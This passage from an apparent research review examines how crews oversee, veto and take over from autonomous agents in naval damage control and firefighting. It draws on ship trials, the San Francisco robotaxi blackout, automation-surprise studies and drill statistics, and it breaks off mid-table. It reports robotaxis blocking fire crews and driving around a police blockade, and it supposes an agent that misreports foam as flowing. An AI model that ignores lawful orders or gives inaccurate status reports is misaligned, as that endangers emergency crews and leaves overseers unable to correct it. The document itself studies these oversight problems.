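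TNO has tested the idea only in workshops. Three experienced navy specialists watched a demonstration in which two fighter jets threatened a frigate that was still dealing with damage and casualties from a drone attack. Human-factors researchers assessed the design separately. Participants liked the plays and the chance to simulate one before starting it. They found the scores hard to interpret, and one asked how to weigh a large fall in anti-submarine defence against a small gain in the safety of personnel. They also couldn't tell whether the system was staying within the limits, which is a serious gap because those limits are one of the commander's main ways of restricting the agents.

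The evaluation also found that the system's plan could diverge from the crew's. If an officer gives a sailor a spoken order, IMMENS has no record of it and may plan as if the sailor were still free. The commander would then be approving plans based on outdated information.

In Britain's Intelligent Ship project, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research agency, tried having many agents work together in a simulated operations room (Cooke and Tate, 2023, *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*). One agent, IBIS, ranked repairs after damage and estimated how long they would take. Another recommended responses to attack, which the operator could accept or veto, depending on the mode. Experienced military advisers played the ship's officers, first with the agents able to exchange information and then with each agent working separately.

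With linked agents, the officers felt less hurried, but they also seemed less aware of the situation in some phases and less inclined to trust the agents. Cooke and Tate call the results only indicative, since there were five runs with a few officers. The linked runs came first, when the officers had less practice, which might explain their lower awareness. It can't easily explain why they felt less hurried, because practice should have made the later, unlinked runs feel easier.

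In the earlier tests, officers kept asking each other whether the system was doing what they wanted, because many automatic processes gave little or no confirmation. The developers built a display to provide it, but the servers didn't have the capacity to run the display in the final test. An officer can't stop an action without knowing that it has begun, so the veto depends on this kind of feedback. Tate and Cooke also report in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, the project's final paper, that trust and awareness suffered when people couldn't tell whether an agent had no plan to offer or was still working on one.

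### Driverless taxis at fire scenes

Driverless taxis have caused fire crews more recorded trouble than any other autonomous agents. In San Francisco, they choose their own routes, and the taxi companies have authority over them. An incident commander is responsible for the whole scene but may have no direct way to order a taxi to move.

Driverless taxis were interfering with emergency crews before the taxis were common. *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (Kerr, 2023) describes an empty car that approached a large fire in February 2023 as police were closing off the area. CTIF's *Self driving AI powered taxis keep interfering with fire scenes in California* lists other cases from that year. One car parked with a tyre on a fire hose, another stopped behind an engine where firefighters were unloading ladders, and a third forced an engine to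 back up and find another way to a burning building. According to Fortune (2025), city officials forwarded dozens of reports of stalled cars before the state allowed the services to expand.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of the city. Cars run by Waymo, which began as a Google project, stalled at dark junctions. The city's transport agency gives a detailed account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Waymo had 829 cars in the area, and between them they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. The cars got going again without anyone having to retrieve them in 96 per cent of cases, but three incidents affected the fire department:

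- At the substation, firefighters had to move a car so that more engines could get in.
- A stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- At a building fire near Grant Avenue, a car blocked an engine. The city had sent companies a message to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m. A dispatcher rang Waymo's emergency line at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to that line during the outage and spent more than two and a half hours on it, mostly on hold. The city had the right to ask for a car to be moved, but getting the request through often took longer than an engine takes to reach a fire.

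SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that the city's records can't separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. Most of the extra emergency calls that day were unrelated to the cars.

Waymo apologised at a hearing in March 2026, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. The company blamed a surge in requests for remote help and said it had adjusted its driving software, trained its hotline staff and begun putting urgent problems first. It agreed that the city relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars. It declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car, figures that would show whether the hotline could cope with another blackout.

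California has since put time limits on the companies. The state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026), and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, give them access to manual controls, and, when local emergency officials close an area electronically, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

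These limits suit the pace of a fire much better. The first engine reached the Grant Avenue fire within four minutes, so an order sent when the engine left could clear moving cars from its path. The order won't help with a car that has stopped because its software can't handle a dark junction. To move that car, firefighters usually try hand signals, then the car's outside speaker, before the company lets them drive it.

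A case in Dallas raised the question of how a company should recognise a lawful order. DeLatte's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (2026) reported that a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion. The car blocked them for more than three minutes while a remote dispatcher asked for the officer's identification, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). The dispatcher's concern was reasonable, since a car should not obey any stranger who claims to be a police officer. But the company could have arranged a way to verify officers before the emergency, for example by giving local dispatchers a code. California's electronic closures avoid the problem because officials send them through an agreed channel.

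Other authorities acted in 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency plans for robotaxis. In July, the federal road safety regulator told autonomous vehicle companies to fix what it called a pattern of interference with first responders, according to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that a San Francisco supervisor proposed such fines the same month.

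The problem has continued under the new rules. In November, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) described a video of a Waymo in San Francisco trying to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. A human driver understands a row of police cars as an order to stay behind them. Hotlines and electronic closures don't cover orders that officers give by where they park.

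### When people are too slow

On the *Shadwell*, automatic mist protected the compartment above a fire many minutes sooner than people with hoses had. If a busy officer had needed to approve the mist first, the delay could have removed much of that advantage, so requiring approval for actions like this can cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

People can let an agent act first and still keep control. A captain who orders that mist may start at 60°C has approved every case that fits the order. Tate and Cooke propose choosing the level of automation for each decision according to the time available, the risk and the complexity. They want a clear policy on when the level changes, so that operators always know what they are responsible for. Barnhoorn and colleagues rely on rehearsal, because a crew that has practised a play knows what the agents will do when it starts. The NASA researchers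 suggest automating a play one step at a time as trust in it grows.

Approval in advance covers only situations that someone foresaw. A captain who approves mist at 60°C may not have thought about a repair party working on live electrical equipment in that compartment. An agent that acts before asking should therefore have narrow permission, announce what it is doing, and act only where the crew can reverse the effect. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a firefighting robot that proposes and explains its next destination and drives there itself. This task is suitable because an operator can usually correct a wrong turn.

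A veto is hardest to provide when the agent must act quickly and nobody can undo the result, such as when it releases gas into a compartment beside an ammunition store. The safeguards above aren't enough in these cases. The crew has to reduce the risk beforehand, perhaps by keeping an exact list of who is in the compartment or by giving everyone who works there breathing apparatus. If it can't, the captain has to decide in advance whether saving the ship justifies the risk to anyone inside, and that decision shouldn't be hidden in the agent's settings.

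### Two people, two orders

Naval researchers have studied how to choose between agents' conflicting proposals more than how an agent should handle conflicting orders from two people. For example, the Intelligent Ship's arbitration program ranked different agents' plans but could not settle which officer was in charge, a question that went unanswered for hours on *Bonhomme Richard*.

Suppose the repair party leader has ordered a drone to watch the heat behind a hose team, and the central station then tells it to look for a casualty further aft. If the latest order or the higher rank takes priority, the drone leaves and the hose team loses its warning without knowing it. If the first order takes priority, the casualty waits. Giving priority to the latest order could also let two officers who don't know each other's orders send the drone back and forth, as Colebank's players did with their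 trucks.

A better rule is to give each agent one named controller at a time. The central station would ask the repair party leader to release the drone, and he would warn the hose team before releasing it. If he didn't answer within, say, 20 seconds, the central station could take the drone, but the drone would have to alert the team before it left. Every order would have to go through the agent's own channel or onto the damage plot, because an agent can't detect a conflict with an order shouted down a passage.

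More people should be able to stop an agent than to give it orders. A firefighter who sees a robot about to crush a hose shouldn't have to find its controller first. Anyone nearby should be able to stop it, but only the controller should restart it. Designers have to decide what "stop" means for each machine, because switching everything off can be the most dangerous choice. The power cut on *Bonhomme Richard*, for example, stopped the fire pumps. An emergency stop on an agent that runs the fire main should leave the water flowing.

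## When the agent fails: noticing, taking over and recovering

When an agent breaks down or someone switches it off, its work stays undone until a person takes over. A crew can prepare for a planned takeover, but an unplanned one usually starts late because the agent may have been failing for some time before anyone notices.

### One stuck valve, from fault to repair

The stuck valve that delayed the *Shadwell*'s water mist by about 14 minutes was hidden because nothing measured whether water was flowing. An agent can also hide a fault. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on automated plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) warns that a controller can compensate for a growing problem until it is beyond control. For example, a pump that speeds up to hold the pressure in a leaking fire main will keep the gauge steady until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems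 to "fail obviously".

Next, someone has to notice the failure. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making people log the readings doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research, describes an "automation conundrum": as automation gets more reliable, its supervisor becomes less likely to spot a problem and step in effectively. For example, if an agent fails once in 200 drills and a ship runs 20 drills a year, the crew will see it fail about once a decade.

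An officer who notices that a compartment is too hot may still not know why. The valve may have stuck, the pipe may have broken or the temperature sensor may be wrong, and each needs a different response. People who have been doing the job themselves already know much of what they need to find the cause. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. An officer who takes over from a failed agent doesn't have that time. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes two displays that researchers have tried with drone operators after an interruption, a short replay of recent events and a timeline with the main events marked.

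Taking over requires people, equipment and skill. In the 2001 trials, sailors took 4 minutes 48 seconds to set boundaries beside the fire where there was no mist. If they needed as long to protect the compartment above, which could ignite after ten minutes, they would have just over five minutes to notice that the nozzles were dry and work out what to do. The stuck valve held back the mist for nearly three times that long.

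On these figures, a hidden failure does the most harm to a skilled crew. The 1998 crew took more than 19 minutes to protect the compartment above, so it would have been too late even if it hadn't relied on an agent. A crew that could do the job in five minutes would lose a compartment it could have saved, because it would be relying on an agent it didn't know had failed. A sensor that confirms water flow is therefore at least as important for a skilled crew as for an unskilled one.

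Finally, the crew has to correct the effects of the error, including the decisions people made because of it. Suppose a drone reports 20 rooms clear, and then its pilot discovers soot on the lens. If nobody knows when the soot appeared, someone has to search all 20 rooms again. But if the drone saved a picture with each report, the pilot might find that only the last four are in doubt.

### The jobs that automation leaves behind

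Bainbridge's larger argument is that designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can and leave people the tasks the designers didn't know how to automate. These tend to be the hardest tasks, and the person who has to take over gets less practice because the automation now does the routine work.

Operators can lose physical skill when they stop using it. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched the machine for months may have become a novice again, and has to take over when something is already wrong. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running the plant manually, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

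Checking a computer's decisions is also hard. Companies install a computer because it can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person, so a person asked to confirm that its decisions are correct can at best judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge also describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

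This argument only partly applies to damage control. Plant operators used to practise by running the plant every day, whereas sailors seldom fight a serious fire and already depend on drills, which can continue after an agent is introduced. The risk is greater for small, frequent jobs, such as investigating a smell of smoke or plotting a false alarm. A navy might also cut its drills because its ships seem able to control damage automatically.

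Fire commanders ashore could lose the ability to recognise familiar situations, which is harder to replace. The officers in Klein and colleagues' study built that ability through long experience. A commander who has learned the job from a drone's summaries may have seen as many fires without learning what a building looks, sounds and feels like before a floor gives way. This is a prediction based on Bainbridge's reasoning, and testing it would take years of comparing officers.

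### Powerful, silent and hard to redirect

A takeover can go wrong even when the machine is working as its designers intended. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, used conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies to explain how airline crews lose track of their automation. Pilots described systems that could do a lot on their own, gave little sign of what they were doing and were hard to redirect quickly. They typically asked "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

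Woods and Sarter use the term "automation surprise" for the moment when a crew finds that the machine isn't doing what they expected. The risk is greatest when three conditions coincide:

- The system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand.
- Its users don't fully understand how it behaves in different situations.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

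Pilots mostly discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the display. For example, the aircraft might fly through the altitude where they expected it to level off. Similarly, a hose team could learn that an agent has closed a valve in the fire main when their hose goes limp, by which time they are already in front of the fire.

The trouble also tends to come when people are busiest. Woods and Sarter's escalation principle holds that people have more to monitor, decide and communicate as a situation gets worse or moves faster. An agent that is awkward to deal with adds most of its extra work at those moments. People may learn more from a language-model agent that can explain its actions than from an old autopilot, but only if they have time to ask.

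Most of the breakdowns that Woods and Sarter describe did no serious harm, because experienced pilots worked around them. Training managers said the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off. Loss of skill is therefore more worrying, because the pilots' skill had kept these breakdowns from becoming accidents.

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software acting on faulty readings from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilots in the first crash had not been told that the software existed. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action* cites two earlier accidents, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, as signs that operators may be unable to retake control when automated equipment fails.

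### Does more automation make takeover harder?

The degree of automation is how much of a task's sensing, deciding and acting the machine does. A machine that highlights a problem has a lower degree than one that also chooses and carries out a response. According to the "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails.

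The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which several of its researchers later defended in a reply to critics (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*). For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means that every step up in automation came with a higher result, and −1 means that every step up came with a lower one.

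| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | <.001 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | .056 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 | .049 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | .03 |

The benefit during normal work is clearer than the other effects. The correlations don't show the size of the effects in seconds or errors, because the method used only the rank order of the results. Most participants were students.

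The sharpest reported drop in performance after a failure came when automation went from presenting information to choosing actions. In the experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after failure was −0.90. But only two of those six experiments measured performance after failure, so the figure is a weak basis for a design rule. The idea is still plausible, because someone who chooses the action has to keep track of the situation.

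*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the idea with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Awareness improved as automation increased, and the predicted harm after a failure didn't appear. In a separate response to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex systems.

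Wickens and colleagues reply that the study wasn't a proper test. The failure was in a plant valve, not in the automation, which helped operators follow procedures. The study measured awareness by asking which readings were important, not what the readings currently were, and with only eight crews in each condition it could easily have missed an effect. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less aware of what was happening.

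Both kinds of failure matter to a ship's crew. The nuclear study gives some reason to expect more automation to help, or at least do no harm, if a pipe bursts while the agent is working. The meta-analysis is the better guide to what happens if the agent itself fails.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer experiment that measured the delay in seconds. In it, 204 students managed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft that might come too close and left the students to decide what to do. For the others, it moved one of the aircraft to a new altitude by itself. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly, and the students had to catch the six that the automation missed.

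Students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they caught about as many, with no significant difference. Students were less likely to catch a conflict the automation missed when their workload or fatigue was above their own average. Each extra point of workload on a ten-point scale divided the odds of catching one by 1.75, and each extra point of fatigue divided them by 1.4.

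Surprisingly, people were more likely to catch a missed conflict when they trusted the automation more than usual. In an earlier experiment by the same group, higher trust had made people slower. Some of the students in the new study may have trusted the automation more because they had learned where it failed, but the experiment can't confirm that. Several of the earlier findings didn't repeat, so it is too soon to build an agent that hands over work according to how its user feels.

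Twelve seconds could matter a great deal to someone under a sagging ceiling, but it is short compared with the 14 minutes for which the *Shadwell*'s valve stayed shut. If these figures are representative, a ship would gain more from a sensor that exposes the fault than from giving the agent less to do. Reducing automation would also lose some of the agent's speed in every fire where it works.

### Faults that a fire brings with it

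A fire can disable an agent and also make it harder for people to check or replace it, whereas in a laboratory the automation usually fails while everything else keeps working. For example, smoke that hides a casualty from a drone's camera also hides the casualty from the pilot watching the video.

Rescue robots have shown some of these faults in field trials with firefighters. Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues describe three trials held in 2011 in *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*. In the first, at a fire department's training centre in Dortmund, professional rescuers drove robots remotely around a staged tunnel accident. The robots lost signal, ran short of battery power, and suffered from the cold and collisions. Three people tried a 15-minute search with one of the robots, and two of the runs ended early, after 10 and 13 minutes.

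By the third trial, in a smoky tunnel full of wrecked vehicles and debris, the robot could find its own way. Every operator let it do so at first but took back control about five metres in, just when the route became harder and they had the most to observe. The robot was slow and sometimes failed, and it didn't explain why it had stopped. Kruijff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate technical reasons for the takeovers from a lack of trust.

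If the radio link is lost, the crew can no longer control a teleoperated robot. An autonomous drone can continue, but the crew stops receiving its findings. The designer has to decide whether the drone should then keep searching, hover or fly back. It may find someone and be unable to report it if it keeps searching, but it may meet the hose team in the doorway if it flies back. The crew at least needs to know beforehand which of these the drone will do, because they can't contact it once the link is lost.

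Damage can also disable the agent and its human backup together. Suppose a hit has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the agent's computer and a 10 per cent chance of injuring the person who would take over. The chance of losing both is 1 per cent if the two events are independent, but it could be close to 10 per cent if the person sits beside the computer. The bomb that hit *Yorktown* disabled a whole repair party at once. A ship should therefore station the backup in another compartment, with a separate power supply and a hand-operated valve.

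Several agents can share a fault too, so a second drone may add less safety than it seems to. Suppose each drone misses 80 per cent of casualties in very thick smoke and 5 per cent elsewhere, and that a tenth of casualties are in very thick smoke. One drone misses 12.5 per cent overall. If the two drones' errors were unrelated, both would miss only 1.6 per cent. But thick smoke affects both drones, so both miss 6.6 per cent, about four times as many. Sending a firefighter to feel under the beds would help more than a third drone, because touch doesn't fail for the same reason.

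If all the repair parties' agents run on the same language model, they may misread an unusual report in the same way. In Wu and colleagues' tests, two leading models from different companies missed different problems, so using both might catch more errors. However, the crew would have to learn how each model tends to behave.

A shared fault can also overwhelm the people who are supposed to step in. During San Francisco's blackout, the stalled taxis sent the company's remote staff a surge of requests for help. A person who can easily handle ten agents failing one at a time may be unable to cope when all ten fail together.

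### A search drone drops out

The Massachusetts Department of Fire Services tested indoor drones in 2025 and then bought three that can send video from hazardous buildings, according to its announcement, *DFS Adds New Interior Drone Resources to Support Fire/Rescue Operations*. The following timeline and its numbers are illustrative. The drone in it is more autonomous than those three, because it searches rooms by itself and watches for heat behind a hose team.

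The department in the example keeps two crews outside: a rapid intervention crew to rescue firefighters, and an "on-deck" crew nearby for new tasks. CDC's *Nine Career Firefighters Injured at Residential Structure Fire*, a report on a fire in Texas, recommends both.

At 0:00 the drone loses its link, and the last picture freezes on the pilot's screen. The hose team has ten minutes of air left and needs four to get out, so it must start leaving by 6:00. The pilot notices the frozen picture at 0:20, tries to reconnect until 0:45, and reaches the commander on a busy channel at 1:05. The commander then has seven new tasks that need 105 seconds of attention. Managing the rest of the fire leaves the commander only 20 seconds free in each minute, so the tasks take three times as long.

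| New task for the commander | Attention needed | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the hose team that nothing is watching the heat behind it | 10 s | 1:35 |
| Get the team's position and air supply | 15 s | 2:20 |
| Ask the pilot which rooms the drone finished | 20 s | 3:20 |
| Correct the search record | 10 s | 3:50 |
| Decide whether the hose team can stay | 20 s | 4:50 |
| Send the on-deck crew to search the other rooms | 20 s | 5:50 |
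| Tell the rapid intervention crew where everyone is | 10 s | 6:20 |

None of these tasks is difficult, but together they delay the search of the remaining rooms by nearly six minutes. They also mean that the rapid intervention crew learns where everyone is only after the hose team should have started to leave. If the commander asked about the rooms first, which would be natural with someone missing, the hose team would wait even longer for its warning.

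An aide could take over the questions to the pilot, the search record and the message to the rapid intervention crew. The order to search would then go out at 4:20, a minute and a half sooner. If the pilot had standing permission to warn the hose team directly, the team could get the warning by 0:30. Both changes help because they take work away from the one person everyone else is calling.

The drone could still have been worth using if it had scanned most of the floor before it dropped out, because the on-deck crew would know better where to start. But the department can't count on a commander who is already busy with the fire to handle a drone failure too.

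Similar problems built up in the human teams in Kruijff and colleagues' second trial. The teams used teleoperated robots and a drone to explore several sites, including a residential building with a simulated fire. Loosely defined roles did little harm while stress was low. Under pressure, teamwork could break down without an agreed procedure, as radio and face-to-face talk became overloaded and people received orders from more than one person.

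### What has happened outside the laboratory

The predictions about failing agents rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Prediction | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People take over more slowly from automation that does more | Laboratory tasks, mostly with students; the nuclear simulator study found no such harm, but its automation never failed |
| People discover a fault late, from its effects | Live-fire ship trials, and real airline incidents and crashes |
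| Skills fade while the agent does the work | Bainbridge's argument from industrial plants and aircraft, not measurements of fire crews |
| Smoke, lost links and weak batteries stop robots | Ship trials and field exercises with firefighters |
| One hit removes an agent and its human backup | Inference; no agent was involved when the bomb hit *Yorktown* |
| One fault stops many agents and swamps their backup | A real emergency, the San Francisco blackout |

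During the fire on *Bonhomme Richard*, the pumps that supplied the foam sprinklers had no power, and this failure was hidden. No agent caused it, but automatic equipment would have needed the same pumps, and an agent that recorded only its own commands could have wrongly reported that the foam was on.

The blackout is the clearest case of autonomous agents failing together during real emergencies. Takeover experiments with one person and one machine can't reproduce that kind of failure.

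## Training and testing before an agent joins a crew

A crew is safer seeing an agent fail for the first time in a drill than at a fire, but there is little research on what drills should teach.

### Two ways to train a team

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, compared two kinds of training in the simulated drone task that Cooke and colleagues had used. Each of the 30 teams had two volunteers, as navigator and photographer. A researcher in another room flew the drone while posing as a program with limited language. Every team studied slides for 30 minutes and flew a 40-minute practice mission. Ten teams learned only the basics, and the other twenty got one of two additions:

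- Coordination training taught people to send information before a teammate needed it. The slides explained what each member could see. In the practice mission the "agent" set an example, sending or requesting information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60.
- Trust-calibration training taught people to expect mistakes. The slides described the agent as unfinished and prone to malfunctions. In the practice mission it was slow to answer, and a researcher told the volunteers to send their message again.

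The teams then flew five missions, the last four with failures. Some were equipment failures, such as a cut link between two members. Others were failures of the "agent", which misunderstood messages, used the wrong speed and altitude, or flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. Teams had between five and a half and ten minutes to overcome each failure.

| Measure | Coordination training, against basic training | Trust-calibration training, against basic training |
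|---|---|---|
| Agent failures overcome | More (p = .024) | No significant difference |
| Equipment failures overcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Efficiency at each target | Higher (p = .007) | No significant difference |
| Reports sent per request made | Higher (p = .030) | No significant difference |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher (p = .002) |
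| Longer questionnaire on trust | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Johnson and colleagues predicted that coordination training would help with equipment failures and trust calibration with agent failures, but neither prediction held. They suggest that coordination training didn't help with equipment failures because it rehearsed one routine exchange, whereas a cut link required people to send messages through a third member, which nobody had practised. Coordination training's benefit for agent failures was unexpected, so someone should repeat the experiment before a brigade relies on the result. The efficiency analysis also treated hundreds of targets as separate observations, although they came from only 30 teams, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

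Trust-calibration training kept trust up through a run of failures, but the study did not show that this trust was well calibrated, because it did not compare trust with how reliable the pilot was. Lower trust would also have changed little, since nobody else could fly the drone. A crew that has learned to expect a drone's mistakes might ignore one that should alarm them. Training should therefore teach crews what to do about each known fault, such as whom to call when the picture freezes.

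### What fire services do now

*Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (Firehouse, 2026), by Michael Leo, who runs the New York fire department's robotics programme, presents the programme as a 14-year process. *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations* (McNabb, 2026) reports a talk in which Leo set out the team's roles. An operator controls the machine, an observer watches for hazards, a data specialist manages the feeds, and an officer interprets the results for the incident commander, who therefore deals with one person however many machines are in use.

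The FDNY has had few chances to learn from using its four-legged robots in real emergencies. Firefighters control them remotely, according to Vision Systems Design's *FDNY to Place Two Boston Dynamics "Spot" Robots in Service* (2022). In February 2026, ABC7 New York's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting* reported only one deployment since 2022, to a fatal garage collapse. Leo's talk the next month described another, to a steam leak near Grand Central, where a robot helped find the source. At that rate, an operator could use the robot at about a dozen incidents over a career in the unit.

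Carlo (2025), in *FDNY training other agencies how to respond to emergencies with drones, robots*, notes the gap between being able to fly a drone and being able to fly one at a building collapse. Operators need practice to close that gap. In April 2025 the New York City Fire Department (FDNY) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a three-day course for instructors from other agencies (Fire and Safety Journal Americas, *FDNY and NIST host 'Train the Trainer' event*, 2025). NIST test methods also helped the FDNY decide what it needed from its first robot for search and hazardous materials.

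Most of this experience is with machines that people steer. It teaches people how to handle the machines, but teaches them less about when to doubt a machine's own decisions. Knowing that will matter more if the department reaches its eventual goal, reported by Newsday, of having an autonomous drone at every firehouse to give crews an early view of a fire.

Drone pilots need a federal licence, but officials told Newsday in 2025 that no national standard existed for emergency agencies. FireRescue1's *CPSE releases implementation guide for drone as first responder programs* (2026) has since announced a 32-page guide from the Center for Public Safety Excellence, a fire-service body, with 21 considerations drawn from the experience of seven fire agencies.

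A proposal from August 2026 concerns people's skills with AI. American fire services assess their members against job performance requirements, which describe the tasks someone must be able to perform to qualify for a position. Brown, Falkenstein-Smith and colleagues, in *From prompting to performance*, suggest writing such requirements for AI at four levels, assigned by task and not by rank:

- Everyone should recognise when an AI system may be confidently wrong.
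- People who use AI should check its output before acting on it and record what they used.
- Specialists should test systems against defined standards and plan for failures.
- Strategists should decide whether to use AI for a purpose at all, and who will oversee it.

The proposal's worked examples are office tasks, such as taking notes at a meeting. It would need more specific wording for the fireground, because "recognize hallucinations" has no conditions or pass mark. A usable version might read: "Given a drone's 'room clear' report and its picture, decide within 15 seconds whether to search by hand, and decide correctly in 18 of 20 cases."

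The 30-team experiment also suggests that awareness may not be enough, because volunteers who had learned about the agent's faults were no better at overcoming them. A companion article by Brown, Falkenstein-Smith and colleagues, *The fire service needs an AI competency framework*, argues that attitudes such as scepticism and accountability may matter more than knowledge or skill. That may be right for someone checking a draft policy at a desk, but a hose team also needs a rehearsed response.

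### What a drill should measure

Job performance requirements assess individuals, and a well-qualified firefighter and a reliable drone can still work badly together. A drill can measure the combination in five ways:

- **Time to contain**, with and without the agent, together with the rooms or compartments lost.
- **Reports sent unasked.** Before the drill, the instructor lists facts that only one member will discover, such as a warm door. Observers then note which of them reach the right person before that person asks. Unlike a count of messages, this gives no credit for chatter.
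- **Reliance when the agent is right and when it is wrong**, as two separate figures.
- **Time to take over**, starting when the fault begins. A clock that starts when someone notices would have missed most of the delay from the *Shadwell*'s stuck mist valve.
- **Performance with the agent suddenly removed**, compared with that of a crew that never had it.

A single figure for how often a crew relies on an agent can hide whether the crew notices the agent's mistakes. Suppose an instructor plants 10 wrong reports among 100. One crew acts without checking on 81 of the 90 correct reports and 8 of the 10 wrong ones, while another acts on 81 and 2. Their totals, 89 and 83, are similar, but the first crew accepts nearly everything and the second can tell good reports from bad. How much a crew should check still depends on how much harm a delay or a mistake would do.

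The removal test measures how much a crew's dependence on the agent slows it down when the agent fails. Suppose a crew contains a fire in 12 minutes with the agent and in 26 when the instructor switches it off halfway, while a crew that never had one takes 20. By average time alone, the agent would be worth having unless it failed in more than 57 per cent of fires. Few chiefs would accept a failure rate near that, because the fire could spread to several more rooms in the extra minutes.

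### What ten clean drills can show

Crews and salespeople naturally point to a run of successful drills. Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of drills, and that the drills are independent. The chance of *n* drills without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives, for large *n*,

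*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent completes ten drills without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 26 per cent. The approximation 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of drills, gives 30 per cent. By that approximation, lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes 300 drills without a failure, or 15 years for a ship that runs 20 a year. If the agent fails one drill in the series, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

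The trials also have to differ from one another. If a brigade runs 60 drills by sending a drone through the same six rooms ten times, and the drone always does the same thing in the same room, only six of the drills count as separate trials, and the bound rises from 5 per cent to 39 per cent.

Crews cannot run enough drills to show that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, but they don't have to wait for rare failures to happen. Testers can measure how often the agent fails by running it alone on recorded or simulated fires, which takes little effort. Instructors can measure how often people catch failures by causing some on purpose in crew drills. If the agent passes all of 300 varied trials, its failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. If crews catch all of 10 planted failures, they probably miss fewer than 30 per cent. Combining the two results gives a rate of uncaught failures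 below 0.3 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence. Showing this with full drills alone would take about 1,000 of them.

The shortcut depends on planted failures resembling real ones. Instructors tend to plant faults they have thought of. Smoke can both make the agent fail and hide the failure from the crew.

### Admitting an agent in stages

A navy or fire brigade can use these tests to give an agent more authority step by step. The table shows how this might work for an agent that isolates breaks in a ship's fire main. The numbers are illustrative.

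| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Go back a stage if | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only: the agent logs what it would do, and the crew doesn't see it | It finds breaks in a simulated fire main, and has no connection that could move a real valve | The log has gaps, or the agent slows other systems (switch it off) | Chief engineer |
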